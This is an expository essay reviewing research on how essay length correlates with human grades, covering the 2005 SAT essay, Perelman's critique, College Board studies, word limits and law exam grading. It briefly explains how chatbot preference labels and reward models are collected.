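# Essay length and human grades: what writing assessment found and what it predicts about rating chatbot responses

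## How essays are graded and why length is disputed

Graders of timed essays tend to give higher scores to longer essays. Specialists in writing assessment have documented this pattern since at least the 1980s and still disagree about why it occurs. Some think longer essays are usually better, so the higher scores are deserved. Others think graders reward length itself. The dispute now also matters for chatbots, because the companies that build them pay people to compare responses of different lengths and then train the chatbots on those choices.

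The best-known case is the essay that the College Board added to its SAT admissions test in March 2005. The essay's scoring procedure involved most of the issues that researchers argue about.

### One essay through the 2005 SAT

Students taking the test got a short passage and a question they had not seen before. Education Week's *The Write Stuff* (2005) printed a sample question about whether people have to be highly competitive to succeed. Students had 25 minutes to take a position and support it with reasoning and with examples from their reading, studies or experience, and no one told them how long the essay should be. Testing specialists call this a timed impromptu essay.

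Staff scanned her pages, and two trained readers each gave the essay a score from 1 to 6. A 6 meant clear and consistent mastery and a 1 meant little or none, according to *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* (2007) by the College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw. Readers gave a 0 only to blank, off-topic or illegible papers. The College Board added the two scores, so a 4 and a 5 made 9 out of 12. If the scores differed by more than one point, such as a 3 and a 5, the College Board used only an expert reader's score, doubled. Education Week put the threshold at more than two points, but Kobrin and colleagues put it at more than one, as did *Scorers of new SAT get ready for essays*, an NBC News report from a trial scoring session.

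Winerip (2005), in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, reported that the readers were told to read each essay once and spend two to three minutes on it. That fits the workload NBC News described, an average of 220 essays in a shift of eight to ten hours, or 2.2 to 2.7 minutes per essay with no breaks.

In holistic scoring, a reader gives an essay one overall score after a single, usually quick, reading. Kobrin and colleagues list many things the readers had to weigh in that time, including the development of a point of view, clear reasoning, sustained focus, the choice of evidence, organization and precise language. Length is not on the list, but it is hard to develop a point of view in 100 words, and the dispute over length starts roughly from that difficulty.

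The speed was deliberate. Daisy Vickers, of the company that devised the writing test for the College Board, told NBC News that scorers who labor over an essay become too analytical, and that the method is meant to capture their first overall impression. The alternative is analytic scoring, in which graders score traits such as content, organization and grammar separately. The College Board moved in that direction in March 2016. Under the newer rules, described in its *SAT Essay Scoring* (2017), two readers each gave separate scores of 1 to 4 for reading, analysis and writing, and the student received three totals instead of one.

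Under any scoring method, readers need some shared idea of what a 4 looks like. They get it from anchor essays, which have already been scored and illustrate each level of the scale. Two months before the first test, a panel of 13 English teachers and testing specialists argued over trial essays until they agreed on scores. An essay by a high school actress received scores from 4 to 6. The panel settled on a 6, even though she used one example where students traditionally give three. The last paper of the day was two pages long, nearly illegible and full of academic-sounding words, and its scores ranged from 2 to 5. One College Board expert first gave it a 5 but changed his mind when he tried to read it aloud, and the panel settled on a 3. This anecdote shows that a quick reading and a slow one can lead to quite different judgments, though it is a single case, and vocabulary and handwriting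 may have affected the scores as well as length.

The anchors soon became part of the dispute. Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted the words in the 16 anchor essays that the College Board used for training and in 38 other graded samples. According to Winerip, he found that the shortest, at around 100 words, scored a 1, the longest, at around 400, scored a 6, and scores for the rest rose almost perfectly with length. If so, readers could have learned from the training essays to reward length without anyone intending it. Kobrin and colleagues objected that Perelman had looked at a limited number of training essays. The objection is fair because people choose anchors to be clear examples of their level, and ordinary essays are messier.

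### Why agreement between graders is not enough

Test makers usually check their graders by measuring how often two of them give the same essay the same score. The *SAT Suite of Assessments Administration Report* (2025) gives exact agreement of 66 percent on the reading score and 70 percent on the analysis score for the SAT essays that Delaware students wrote in 2020. Some of that agreement is chance, because the scale has only four points. If two graders assigned scores at random, each giving 10 percent of essays a 1, 40 percent a 2, 40 percent a 3 and 10 percent a 4, they would still match on 34 percent of essays.

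A deeper problem is that graders can agree perfectly and still give scores that lack validity, meaning that the scores don't measure what the test claims to measure. Suppose two graders both count words and convert the count to a score with the same table. They will agree on every essay, so their scores will be as reliable, or consistent, as possible, but a university that used those scores would learn only how much each applicant had written.

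*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a program that the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, uses to score essays. Developers of such programs had mostly defended them by showing that program and human agree about as often as two humans do. Attali and Burstein considered this defense too weak, because a program that looked only at length could agree with human graders almost as well as the humans agree with each other, and such a program is clearly not valid. Similarly, human graders could agree closely because they all recognized good writing or because they all relied on length.

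Perelman argues in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012) that test makers caused this problem themselves. He recounts that in the early twentieth century, the College Board gave applicants an hour and a choice of questions, and its graders disagreed badly. After the Second World War, testers increased agreement by giving everyone the same question, scoring on a holistic scale with a written guide, and sharply cutting the writing time. Perelman strongly opposes the resulting tests and tells this history as part of his case against them. Still, those changes did not guarantee that graders were agreeing about the right thing.

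The ability that a test is meant to measure is called its construct. A feature of an essay is construct-relevant if it is part of that ability and construct-irrelevant if it is not. People have to decide which features are relevant. The SAT panel took no marks off for bad handwriting. More surprisingly, the College Board also told scorers to overlook errors of fact that did not affect the quality of the essay, and gave the example of a student who dates the start of the American Revolution to 1842. The test treated such errors as construct-irrelevant. The status of length has never been as settled, and the two sides of the dispute disagree about whether it is construct-relevant.

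### Correlation and shared variance

Most of the evidence comes as correlations, so a small example may help. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At 1 they rise together in perfect step, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation at all. Take five essays:

| Words | Score | Score predicted from words |
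|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 250 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 350 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 3 | 4.2 |

The correlation between word counts and scores in the table is 0.6. Squaring it gives the shared variance, 0.36. The average score is 3, and guessing 3 for every essay would give errors of 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0 points, whose squares add up to 10. The predictions in the last column use the word counts and come from the best-fitting straight line. Their squared errors add up to 6.4. Knowing the word counts therefore reduces the total squared error by 3.6, or 36 percent.

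Real figures are similar. Kobrin and colleagues found a correlation of .62 between word count and score on the 2005 SAT essay, so word count accounted for 39 percent of the variance in scores. For comparison, the Delaware students' reading and writing scores for the same essay correlated at .80, which means they shared 64 percent of their variance.

"Accounted for" is a statistical phrase and does not imply causation. A correlation of .62 could arise because graders rewarded length, or because good writers had more to say, even if graders never noticed length.

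### Two readings of the length effect

In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (2020), Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues call the two positions the "appropriate heuristic assumption" and the "judgment bias assumption."

The appropriate-heuristic reading holds that length is a good rule of thumb for quality and that graders are right to reward it, because longer essays are better developed or show greater fluency. Kobrin and colleagues argue that SAT writers need a certain amount of space to develop a point of view, and development is one of the things readers are supposed to score. The fluency argument is that a student who can produce 400 coherent words in 25 minutes has a skill that a student who manages 150 may not have. Fleckenstein and colleagues add that this argument is stronger for people writing in a foreign language, who have to give so much attention to vocabulary and grammar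 that producing a long text at all may be a sign of competence.

On the judgment-bias reading, graders reward length beyond what it indicates about the quality of the writing. Perelman took this view in the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT* in 2005, writing that the essay test "encourages wordiness" and that he could guess a sample's score from across a room. His later chapter argues that the timed impromptu essay has no counterpart in ordinary life, since no boss emails an employee a maxim about failure and success and asks for a well-organized response in 25 minutes. Length matters so much, he thinks, because students are writing quickly about something they have hardly thought about. This is an objection to the task more than to the graders, and perfectly fair grading would not resolve it.

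Length could also be partly relevant and partly irrelevant, and then the question is how much of the effect belongs to each part.

The two explanations predict different results in a study that controls for writing ability, meaning that it statistically compares students of equal ability who wrote essays of different lengths. If length earns points because it reflects ability, abler students should write noticeably longer essays, and word count should add little to predictions of scores once ability is known. If graders are biased, word count should still predict scores among equally able students. Fleckenstein and colleagues set out these expectations before testing them on students in Germany and Switzerland. Finding that word count still predicts scores would support bias but not prove it, because an essay may be both longer and better than its author's other test results would suggest.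 A good writer can have a bad day, and a weaker one can get a question that suits them.

Kobrin and colleagues proposed an experiment in which graders would score essays that had the same topic and examples and differed only in length. Graders biased toward length should give the longer version a higher score, while graders who respond to development should score the two alike or even mark the padded one down.

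A grader with two minutes per essay might use length as a heuristic for how well the essay is developed, and in ordinary essays that heuristic might be right most of the time. Experimenters who break the usual link between length and quality would fool this grader and record a bias, even though the same habit does little harm in normal grading. Such experiments can show that graders respond to length, but how often this misleads them depends on how closely length tracks quality in the essays they normally see.

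So neither kind of study is enough alone. Powers (2005) made the same point in *Wordiness*, a review for the Educational Testing Service of response length as a threat to the validity of written tests. In a passage that Fleckenstein and colleagues quote, he recommends correlational studies for ruling out length as a cause of scores, since a feature unrelated to scores is unlikely to cause them, and experiments for establishing causes more firmly.

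### What a preference label is

Chatbot developers collect human judgments as comparisons instead of grades. A crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online, reads a prompt that a user might type and two responses to it, then chooses the better response, usually following written guidelines about qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Some developers also let workers declare a tie or mark how strong their preference is. The recorded choice is called a preference label. This method doesn't require workers to learn a scoring scale, and often only one worker judges each pair. Developers gather many thousands of these labels and commonly use them to train a reward model, a program that predicts which response people would choose. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses get higher predicted ratings.

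## Word count and scores on timed tests

In March 2005, the month of the first SAT essay, Les Perelman attended a conference panel about the new test. It seemed to him that longer sample essays got higher scores no matter what the student had written. A man from the College Board told him he was jumping to conclusions, so Perelman counted the words in the samples and put the counts and scores into a spreadsheet. In a radio interview that May, Connecticut Public's *MIT Professor Finds Fault with SAT Essay*, he added that he could tell what score an unmarked sample would get before he read it.

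Over the next few weeks Perelman did the same with every graded sample the College Board had made public. Winerip lists 54 of them: the 16 anchor essays, 15 samples from a booklet for high schools, and 23 from the College Board's website. Perelman told him that anyone who graded these essays on length alone would "be right over 90 percent of the time," which means at least 49 correct grades out of 54.

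The figure is hard to check. Neither Winerip nor Perelman's own article in the Los Angeles Times gives the rule for turning word counts into grades. Perelman also tested the pattern on the same 54 essays in which he found it, and a rule fitted to 54 essays will usually do worse on new ones. According to Salon's *Testing, testing*, whose writer disclosed that Perelman was a family friend, he correctly guessed the scores of ten sample essays from their length, but those were also College Board samples.

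Winerip's article appeared on May 4, three days before the second sitting of the test. Emily Rackleff, a high school junior in Oregon, told Salon that she and her friends heard about the count on their way to the exam and "all tried to write as much as possible." Some students may already have had the idea of writing long essays. CJR's *Obfuscate Your Way to The Top* (2005) reported that three authors from the Princeton Review, a test-coaching company, had predicted in The Atlantic that the best scores would go to essays that were "earnest, long-winded, and predictable."

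The College Board first replied that longer essays generally do score higher, and that they should. Perelman said he would give the reply "about a 3." Chiara Coletti, the College Board's vice president of public affairs, told Salon that graders see "plenty of essays" that are long but never develop a point of view, and short ones that accomplish an amazing amount. She also said such cases are rare. Those two claims seem to conflict, and settling the matter required a count of ordinary essays.

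### Why sample essays exaggerate the link

Sample essays are not a random selection, and there are two reasons to expect them to make length look more important than it is.

The samples are clear examples of their score level. Someone looking for a typical 4 will probably pass over a brilliant 180-word essay and a rambling 450-word one, so the set leaves out the exceptions that would weaken the correlation between length and score.

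The other reason is that training samples have to cover the whole scale, including the very low and very high scores that are uncommon among real essays. These extreme cases strengthen a correlation. For example, age predicts height very well in a group that mixes five-year-olds with fifteen-year-olds, but rather badly within one school class.

Kobrin and colleagues objected that Perelman had used only training essays. This is slightly inaccurate, since 38 of the 54 essays came from the booklet and the website, but the error makes little difference because the College Board had also picked those to illustrate scores.

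### The College Board's count

Kobrin, Deng and Shaw published their own count in 2007, using 2,820 essays from the first three sittings, in March, May and June 2005. The essays answered six questions, one for the East Coast and one for the West Coast at each sitting. They aimed to match the ethnic and language make-up of all test-takers, but added students from groups that would otherwise have been too small to analyze.

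Temporary staff counted the words. For about a tenth of the essays, a second person repeated the count. The two counts were within two words of each other 77 percent of the time and within 50 words 94 percent of the time. Random miscounts weaken a correlation, so the true link between length and score was probably a little stronger than the measured one.

The essays averaged 290 words and ranged from 1 to 619. Scores averaged 7.1 on a scale of 2 to 12. In this sample, the correlation between word count and score was .62, which Kobrin and colleagues called "not nearly as high as previous critics have claimed." They were right, but .62 is still high for a measure that doesn't depend on what the words mean.

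The correlation also didn't depend much on the question or the student. Across the six questions it ran from .57 to .68, or 32 to 46 percent of the variance. It was .65 for male students and for Asian students, .61 for White students, .60 for female students and .59 for Black and Hispanic students, and none of the differences between groups were statistically significant. It was .63 for students whose best language was not English and .62 for those whose best language was. One might expect a bigger gap if length were a much better sign of skill in people who are less fluent in a language, as some researchers argue for foreign-language essays.

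Two of the three sittings came after Winerip's article, so a few of these students may have made their essays longer on purpose. The published correlations combine or separate essays by question and by group but not by date, so they can't show whether the article had any effect.

Critics had also accused the test of rewarding the five-paragraph essay, a school formula with an introduction, three supporting paragraphs and a conclusion. Students who wrote five paragraphs had the highest average score, 7.7, compared with 5.6 for those who wrote one. But essays with more paragraphs also had more words, and among essays of similar length the number of paragraphs made little difference. Word count alone explained 39.0 percent of the variance in scores, and adding the number of paragraphs, the use of the first person and whether the essay reached a second page raised this to only 41.8 percent.

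### The second page

The second-page result matters despite its small contribution to that total. Some students believed that an essay reaching the second page would look longer and so score better. Kobrin and colleagues found that 84 percent of essays reached it, and that these averaged 7.4 points while the rest averaged 5.3. The effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was 1.19, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

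Most of this gap is due to length, since longer essays fill more pages. After a statistical adjustment for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5, and the effect size fell to .40. If two students each wrote 250 words, but one had larger handwriting and ran onto a second page while the other finished on the first, the adjusted figures suggest that the student with larger handwriting would score about 0.7 points higher on average.

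Graders seem to be responding here to how long an essay looks, since larger handwriting doesn't make an argument better developed. That counts against the view that they reward length only because longer essays are better developed, but there are other possible explanations. Some of the word counts were wrong, so reaching the second page may partly reflect true length that the recorded counts missed. Small, cramped handwriting may also be harder to read. And the adjustment for word count probably assumed that each extra word goes with the same gain in score. If very short essays score even lower than a straight line predicts, some of their disadvantage would show up as a second-page effect. I count this as modest evidence for bias. A proper test would have graders score the same essay in two sizes of handwriting.

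### What 100 more words go with

A correlation of .62 doesn't tell a student how many points are involved. The averages and spreads that Kobrin and colleagues published make it possible to work that out. The standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average, was 81.5 words for length and 1.7 points for scores. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two:

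slope = .62 × 1.7 ÷ 81.5 ≈ 0.013 points per word

So 100 more words go with about 1.3 more points. The line passes through the average essay, which had 290 words and scored 7.1, and this gives the predictions in the table. The last column uses the typical error around the line, 1.36 points, and assumes the errors follow a bell curve.

| Words | Predicted score (2 to 12) | Range for about two thirds of essays |
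|---|---|---|
| 190 | 5.8 | 4.4 to 7.2 |
| 290 | 7.1 | 5.7 to 8.5 |
| 390 | 8.4 | 7.0 to 9.8 |
| 490 | 9.7 | 8.3 to 11.0 |

The ranges overlap a lot. If one student writes 100 words more than another, the longer essay will get the higher score roughly three times out of four, leaving ties aside. Someone who knew only an essay's word count could guess its score to within one point about 54 percent of the time. That is only somewhat better than guessing 7.1 for every essay, which would succeed about 44 percent of the time.

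Kobrin and colleagues made the same point with two essays, one of 329 words that got a perfect 12 and one of only 220 words that got an 11. The line predicts 6.2 for 220 words, so the shorter essay scored almost five points above the prediction. This shows that a short essay could do very well, but not that it happened often. Under the same bell-curve assumption, one would expect less than one case this extreme among 2,820 essays. The 220-word essay must have reached the second page, because no essay that stayed on the first scored above 10.

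The same figures help to explain what Perelman saw. Using them to predict length from score gives about 140 words for the lowest possible total and about 440 for the highest. His samples ran from around 100 to around 400 words, so he had the general pattern about right. If the samples were spread evenly over the six levels, their scores would vary twice as much as real scores do, which would raise the correlation from .62 to about .85 without any change in grading. Yet a person guessing from length would still name the right level a little less than half of the time. To reach 90 percent, the samples must also have been unusually clear examples of their levels, or Perelman's rule must have fitted the quirks of a small set.

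### Why the slope is not advice

Perelman told Winerip that his advice to students was to write "as long as possible." The slope of 1.3 points per 100 words is consistent with this advice, but it comes from comparing different students, so it doesn't directly measure how a student's score would change if they wrote more.

Students who wrote 390 words probably differed in other ways from those who wrote 290. More of the first group may have understood the question immediately, had a good example ready or been able to write quickly and coherently. Word count also correlated at .42 with the score for the whole writing section, most of which came from multiple-choice questions. That correlation is partly due to the essay being included in the section score, but it is also consistent with students who wrote more being somewhat better at the rest of the section.

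A student who has made her argument in 290 words and has five minutes left could add 100 words repeating it, add 100 words on a second example, or correct her mistakes. Both additions would lengthen the essay equally, but a fair grader would reward only the example. The slope averages over everything that made some essays longer than others, so it can't be used to predict how much repetition alone would raise her score. Repetition might add nothing, or the full 1.3 points if graders reward length itself. Kobrin and colleagues warned against using their results to design test preparation until someone had run experiments.

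A student can write a fairly long essay with little effort. Sho Uemura, then 16, told Salon that he had thought the May question was inane, filled most of the space with a "boring, formulaic five-paragraph essay" in about 20 minutes, and drowsed for much of the remaining time. His essay would still count as fairly long in any study of essay length, regardless of its quality.

### Other timed tests

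The SAT figure was near the middle of the range that most earlier studies found. Fleckenstein and colleagues, summarizing a review by Powers, report that most of those studies found correlations between .50 and .70, or 25 to 49 percent shared variance, and that nine out of ten measured length by counting words. Powers called his review selective, so the range describes the studies he chose rather than all the available ones.

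Kobrin and colleagues cite four studies from 1987 to 1994 with an average correlation between length and score in the .60s. They don't give a figure for each study, but the essays and graders differed considerably. *Remote Scoring of Essays* (Breland and Jones, 1988) used college freshmen's essays on two topics and two sets of readers. One set trained and worked together under supervision, and the other worked at home with only written instructions. *A Study of Gender and Performance on Advanced Placement History Examinations* (Breland, Danos and colleagues, 1991) used history exams, where graders are supposed to judge historical content. Another study included both handwritten and word-processed essays. Testing researchers therefore knew about the link with length well before the SAT had an essay.

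In an earlier study, *Perceptions of Writing Skills*, Breland and Jones (1982) examined what influenced graders, though length wasn't their main subject. They had readers rate 806 essays from a December 1979 College Board test on 20 characteristics, then checked which ratings best matched the essays' original scores. Ratings of organization, transitions, supporting evidence and original ideas matched the scores most closely, and those of punctuation and subject-verb agreement matched less closely. This gives some support to the view that longer essays score higher because their content is better, since supporting evidence takes up space and correct punctuation doesn't. However, the readers could see how long each essay was, and a long essay may have seemed well supported just because it was long.

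Fleckenstein and colleagues also describe a study of primary school pupils that found a similar contrast. Text length correlated at .62 with both the overall rating and the content rating, but at only .09 with the rating for correct grammar and spelling. If raters had simply been impressed by long texts, the language rating should also have risen somewhat with length, but it barely did. However, errors may be easier to judge objectively, which would keep a general impression from affecting that rating.

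The link was stronger on the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). The test's makers wanted to know whether their scoring program did more than measure length, which is the subject of *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004). Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a result that the number of words and its square together explain 53 percent of the variance in human ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about .73. Including the square means that an extra 100 words can go with a large gain for a short essay and a small one for a long essay.

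A small study in Ohio found this kind of bend under SAT conditions. In the conference presentation *WAC in High School Settings* (2012), 42 high school juniors wrote for 25 minutes and 20 English teachers scored every paper, which makes 840 readings. The papers fell into four bands of length:

| Words | Average score (out of 40) |
|---|---|
| 51 to 159 | 15 |
| 160 to 267 | 21 |
| 268 to 375 | 24 |
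| 376 to 477 | 26 |

Scores were 6 points higher in the second-lowest length band than in the lowest, and the differences between the next bands were 3 and then 2 points. The correlation between word count and score ranged from .60 to .71, depending on the group of teachers. The sample was only 42 students, all from one school, so the exact numbers are unreliable. If gains on the SAT shrank in a similar way, the figure of 1.3 points per 100 words would be too low for very short essays and too high for long ones.

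### Milo Beckman's classmates

The most widely publicized follow-up to Perelman came from Milo Beckman, a 14-year-old student at Stuyvesant High School in New York. He had taken the SAT twice and scored higher on the second essay, which was longer, although he thought it was worse and later found that he had got a fact in it badly wrong. Good Morning America's *Has Teen Unlocked the Secret to a Better SAT Score?* (2010) describes how he asked fellow students for their scores and the number of lines they had written. Salon (2010) adds that he gathered the data through Facebook and wanted to check Perelman's finding on real essays instead of samples.

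Beckman got 115 replies, and longer essays almost always had higher scores. He put the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance at 10⁻¹⁸. If he used the standard test, that probability implies a correlation of about .7, with length and score sharing about half their variance, somewhat above the College Board's figure.

The tiny probability rules out luck, but not other explanations. Students chose whether to reply, and those whose results fit what Beckman suspected may have been more likely to do so. They reported their own scores and counted their own lines, so anyone who knew his suspicion could have rounded in his favor. The number of lines also depends on handwriting, not just the number of words. Finally, everyone in the main comparison came from the same school, which admits students by competitive exam and is not representative of the country.

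Beckman saw the most serious objection, that better students might write more. He therefore looked at students who had taken the test more than once, and found that every one of them scored the same or higher on their longer essay. This is better than comparing different students because it holds the writer constant. But a question that suits the student may still produce an essay that is both longer and better, and if the longer essay was usually the second, practice could also explain the result. It would also help to know how many students retook the test and how many of them got the same score both times, but Good Morning America mentions neither.

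The College Board told the program that it admired Beckman's diligence but disagreed with his findings. It explained, essentially as it had in 2005, that longer samples commonly "more effectively convey nuanced, persuasive arguments." Perelman said Beckman had confirmed his research.

Perelman later combined Beckman's data with those of Kobrin and colleagues, other College Board studies and tests he had administered. In his 2012 chapter, he puts the variance shared by length and score at 40 to 60 percent for 25-minute essays, and adds that it falls when students have more time. For a typical short timed essay, about 40 percent is a better guess than 60. The College Board's large sample gave 39 percent, most of the studies in Powers's review gave less than 50 percent, and the figures above 50 percent come from TOEFL essays and one group of teachers in Ohio.

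## How writing time, preparation and word limits change the link

Perelman thinks the 40 to 60 percent figure comes from the 25-minute limit. He reports that length and score share about 20 percent of their variance when students have an hour, and 10 percent or less when they have 72 hours. He says the link also weakens when students know the subject beforehand, presumably because graders then have something besides length to reward.

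If he is right, the SAT result is better evidence about short tests than about graders. But the tests he compared differed in many ways besides time.

### Where the three figures come from

Perelman lists his sources together. Two of them, by Kobrin and colleagues and by Beckman, studied the SAT essay, so their data belong to the 25-minute figure. *Factors in Performance on Brief, Impromptu Essay Examinations*, by Bonner, Breland and Kubota, used short essays from a 1990 College Board test. The one-hour and 72-hour figures most likely come from the online and timed assessments that Perelman himself gave at MIT.

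If so, the writers changed along with the time limit. MIT students are much more alike in academic ability than SAT takers, so if length is partly a sign of ability, the link should be weaker among them even on a 25-minute essay. The graders and questions were different too. The 72-hour essays may also have had a recommended length, since Perelman points out that most college assignments do and that the timed impromptu essay is unusual in having none.

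He describes the decline as exponential, meaning that the share falls by the same proportion with each extra minute. If the share fell this way from 50 percent at 25 minutes to 20 percent at an hour, it would be about 4 percent at two hours and close to zero at four. Three points are too few to establish such a curve, but other long exams provide a rough check.

### Longer exams on familiar subjects

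Two of them come from England, where students take GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18. Benton's *How much do I need to write to get top marks?* (2017) covers a 45-minute GCSE essay on English literature, which students had prepared for. A computer estimated word counts from images of 5,000 handwritten scripts. Cambridge Assessment's *How much do I need to write to get top marks at A level?* (2018) repeats the analysis on 5,010 scripts from a two-hour exam with two essays.

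Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, gave the longest exam and published the results on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. The 81 students in his class had four hours and could use their books and notes. They answered 13 multiple-choice questions, worth a third of the grade, and wrote one essay, with a median length of about 3,750 words. Volokh correlated essay length with the total score, which included the multiple-choice questions.

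| Exam | Time | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT essay | 25 minutes | .62 | 39% |
| GCSE English literature | 45 minutes | .46 | 21% |
| A level English literature | 2 hours for two essays | .47 | 22% |
| Volokh's law exam | 4 hours | .60 | 36% |

The English results are close to Perelman's 20 percent for one hour, but the link between length and grades was no weaker at A level than in the shorter GCSE exam. Both exams differ from the SAT mainly because students prepare the subject beforehand. This fits the idea that graders can then reward knowledge as well as length, although errors in the computer's word counts would also have weakened the correlations somewhat.

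Volokh's exam is harder to reconcile with this pattern. His students knew the subject and had almost ten times as long as SAT takers, yet the correlation between length and grade was nearly the same. With only 81 students, the true shared variance could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 52 percent, but even 19 percent is far above what the exponential curve predicts for a four-hour exam.

One reason may be that four hours was not much time for this task. A student who spent the entire exam writing a median-length essay would have written almost 16 words a minute, compared with about 12 for the average SAT taker. I suspect the number of minutes matters less than whether students run out of time before they run out of things to say. If so, Perelman's 72-hour essays would be a different case, because three days is more than enough time to type an essay.

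### Giving the same writers more time

A better test of the time explanation is to have the same people write under two limits. Powers and Fowles (1997), in *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, did this with about 300 paid volunteers who had taken the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. Each volunteer wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60, and the researchers randomly assigned small groups to start with either the 40-minute or the 60-minute essay. Experienced university faculty scored the essays.

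The extra 20 minutes raised scores by an average of 0.9 points on a scale of 2 to 12. Under both limits, people who described themselves as fast writers scored about 1.5 points higher than those who described themselves as slow. This suggests that the shorter limit didn't mainly reward speed, because slow writers would then have gained more from the extra time. Scores also matched other signs of writing ability, such as grades in writing-heavy courses, about equally well under both limits.

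This counts somewhat against Perelman, but the study measured scores, not word counts, so it can't show whether the link between them changed. A comparison of 40 and 60 minutes is also weak evidence about the difference between 25 minutes and three days. Powers and Fowles also doubted that their groups differed only in speed. The fast writers averaged 552 on the GRE's verbal section, compared with 472 for the slow writers, and only 1 percent of the fast writers said that English was not their best language, compared with 19 percent of the slow writers. Speed and skill seem to go together, which supports the view that length is a fair sign of fluency, but slow writers may therefore have needed more than time. Test developers and readers told Powers and Fowles that weaker writers who get extra time often go on writing poorly instead of improving what they have.

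The same experiment also tested a mild form of preparation by giving each volunteer one of the two topics in advance and the other only at the test. Seeing the topic beforehand made no significant difference to scores. But the topics were general statements, such as "The absence of choice is very rare," and even a week of thinking about one doesn't give a volunteer the kind of body of knowledge that a literature or law student can display.

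### How a word limit weakens the correlation

A word limit can reduce the correlation between length and grades even if graders respond to length exactly as before. Essays from the extremes of the scale made the link look stronger in the College Board's samples, and a limit that keeps all essays about the same length makes it look weaker.

Statisticians call this range restriction. Call the original correlation r, so that length accounts for r² of the variance in scores and everything else for 1 − r². Now let k be the new spread of lengths divided by the old one. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so length's contribution becomes r²k², while everything else still contributes 1 − r². Length's new share of the total is r²k² / (1 − r² + r²k²), and its square root is the new correlation:

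r' = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

The correlation between essay length and score on the SAT was .62, so length accounted for about 38 percent of the variance in scores (the published analysis gives 39 percent because of rounding). The standard deviation of essay length was 81.5 words.

| k | Spread of lengths (words) | New correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | .62 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 61 | .51 | 26% |
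| 0.5 | 41 | .37 | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 20 | .19 | 4% |

Graders in every row give an essay the same 1.3 extra points for 100 extra words. Even so, halving the spread of essay lengths cuts the variance shared by length and grade by almost two thirds.

One assignment range that Perelman mentions is 250 to 300 words. If essays were spread evenly over that range, the standard deviation would be about 14 words, and the formula gives a shared variance of 2 percent. Even a professor who rewarded length as strongly as the SAT readers did would see almost no advantage for longer papers, because 50 extra words would be worth only about 0.65 points and other differences between papers would easily hide that. Perelman observes that longer papers within an assigned range are usually no better than shorter ones and treats this as evidence that the timed impromptu is abnormal, but the narrow range could also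 explain it.

The formula strictly applies to selecting essays of similar length from an existing set, whereas a word limit changes what people write. Suppose a strong student would have written 450 words but has to stop at 300. She probably still writes a better essay than a weaker student who also stops at 300. Her ability still raises her score but no longer raises her word count, so the correlation could fall further than the formula predicts.

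The weakest relationship between length and grade in Perelman's chapter comes from a 1990 study by Norton, in which 98 psychology students wrote essays with no time limit but a maximum of 1,250 words. Length and grade shared only 1.7 percent of their variance, a correlation of about .13. With so few students, the true share could be anything from zero to about 10 percent, but even 10 percent is well below the SAT result.

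The word limit alone probably doesn't explain the weaker correlation. To reduce the SAT correlation that much, the limit would have to shrink the spread of lengths, relative to the average, to about a sixth of what it was on the SAT. The standard deviation there was 28 percent of the average length. A sixth of that is a little under 5 percent, or about 60 words for a 1,250-word essay. Many students do write right up to a limit, but only a very uniform class would produce a spread that small.

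More likely, the tutors also had other things to reward. Essays got higher marks when students had spent more time on them, used more books, cited more references and included more research. When Norton interviewed the six tutors who marked the essays, they put the most weight on argument. A student can't show much of this in a 25-minute essay on an unseen question. The study therefore gives some support to the knowledge explanation, but it changed the time, subject and word limit together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

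Researchers could separate these effects better by reporting both the correlation and the average change in score per extra 100 words. If a word limit only narrows the range of lengths, the correlation should fall but the change per 100 words should stay about the same. If preparation makes graders pay less attention to length, both should fall.

### First-year law grades

In 2016 several legal websites told students that longer exam answers earn better grades. Their source was *Speed Matters*, a working paper by two law professors and a statistician at Brigham Young University. Reeves reports in *The Longer the Answer, The Higher The Law Exam Grade* that the paper covered more than 5,000 first-year exams by 839 students over six years. According to ABA Journal's *Is verbosity rewarded in law school?*, a student who earned a 3.3 would likely have got a 3.4 with 923 more words. The data compare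 different students, so they don't justify that prediction about a single student.

In an earlier study with another statistician, *Pen or Printer* (Augustine-Adams, Hendrix and Rasband, 2001), the two law professors examined whether students should type or handwrite their exams. They collected 2,588 first-year exams, and the exam software counted the characters in the typed ones. Grades rose by about 0.021 for every 1,000 characters, on a scale where 4.0 is the top grade. A 30,000-character answer would on average get a grade about 0.3 higher than a 15,000-character one.

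At six characters per word, including the space, the older study's slope implies that about 800 extra words go with a tenth of a grade point, close to the later study's figure of 923. A rise of a tenth in a student's first-year average could move them from 73rd to 53rd in a class of 148. But 800 words is nearly three SAT essays, so the gain per word is modest. Neither result is a correlation, so they don't show how much of the variance in grades length accounts for.

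Long answers have a particular advantage on these exams. In a typical first-year question, students read a complicated story, then find and analyze the legal issues in it. A student who finds nine issues will normally write more than one who finds five, and deserves a better grade.

Comparing typed and handwritten exams gives some idea of whether length also helps students who know equally well what to say. After adjusting for admissions test scores, college grades and other factors, Augustine-Adams and colleagues found that typed exams earned about 0.11 more than handwritten ones. Typists may have written more in the time available, or professors may have found typed answers more pleasant to read. Length alone would explain the gap only if typists wrote about 5,200 more characters than handwriters, or nearly 900 words. That seems possible in a long exam, but the software couldn't measure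 the length of handwritten answers.

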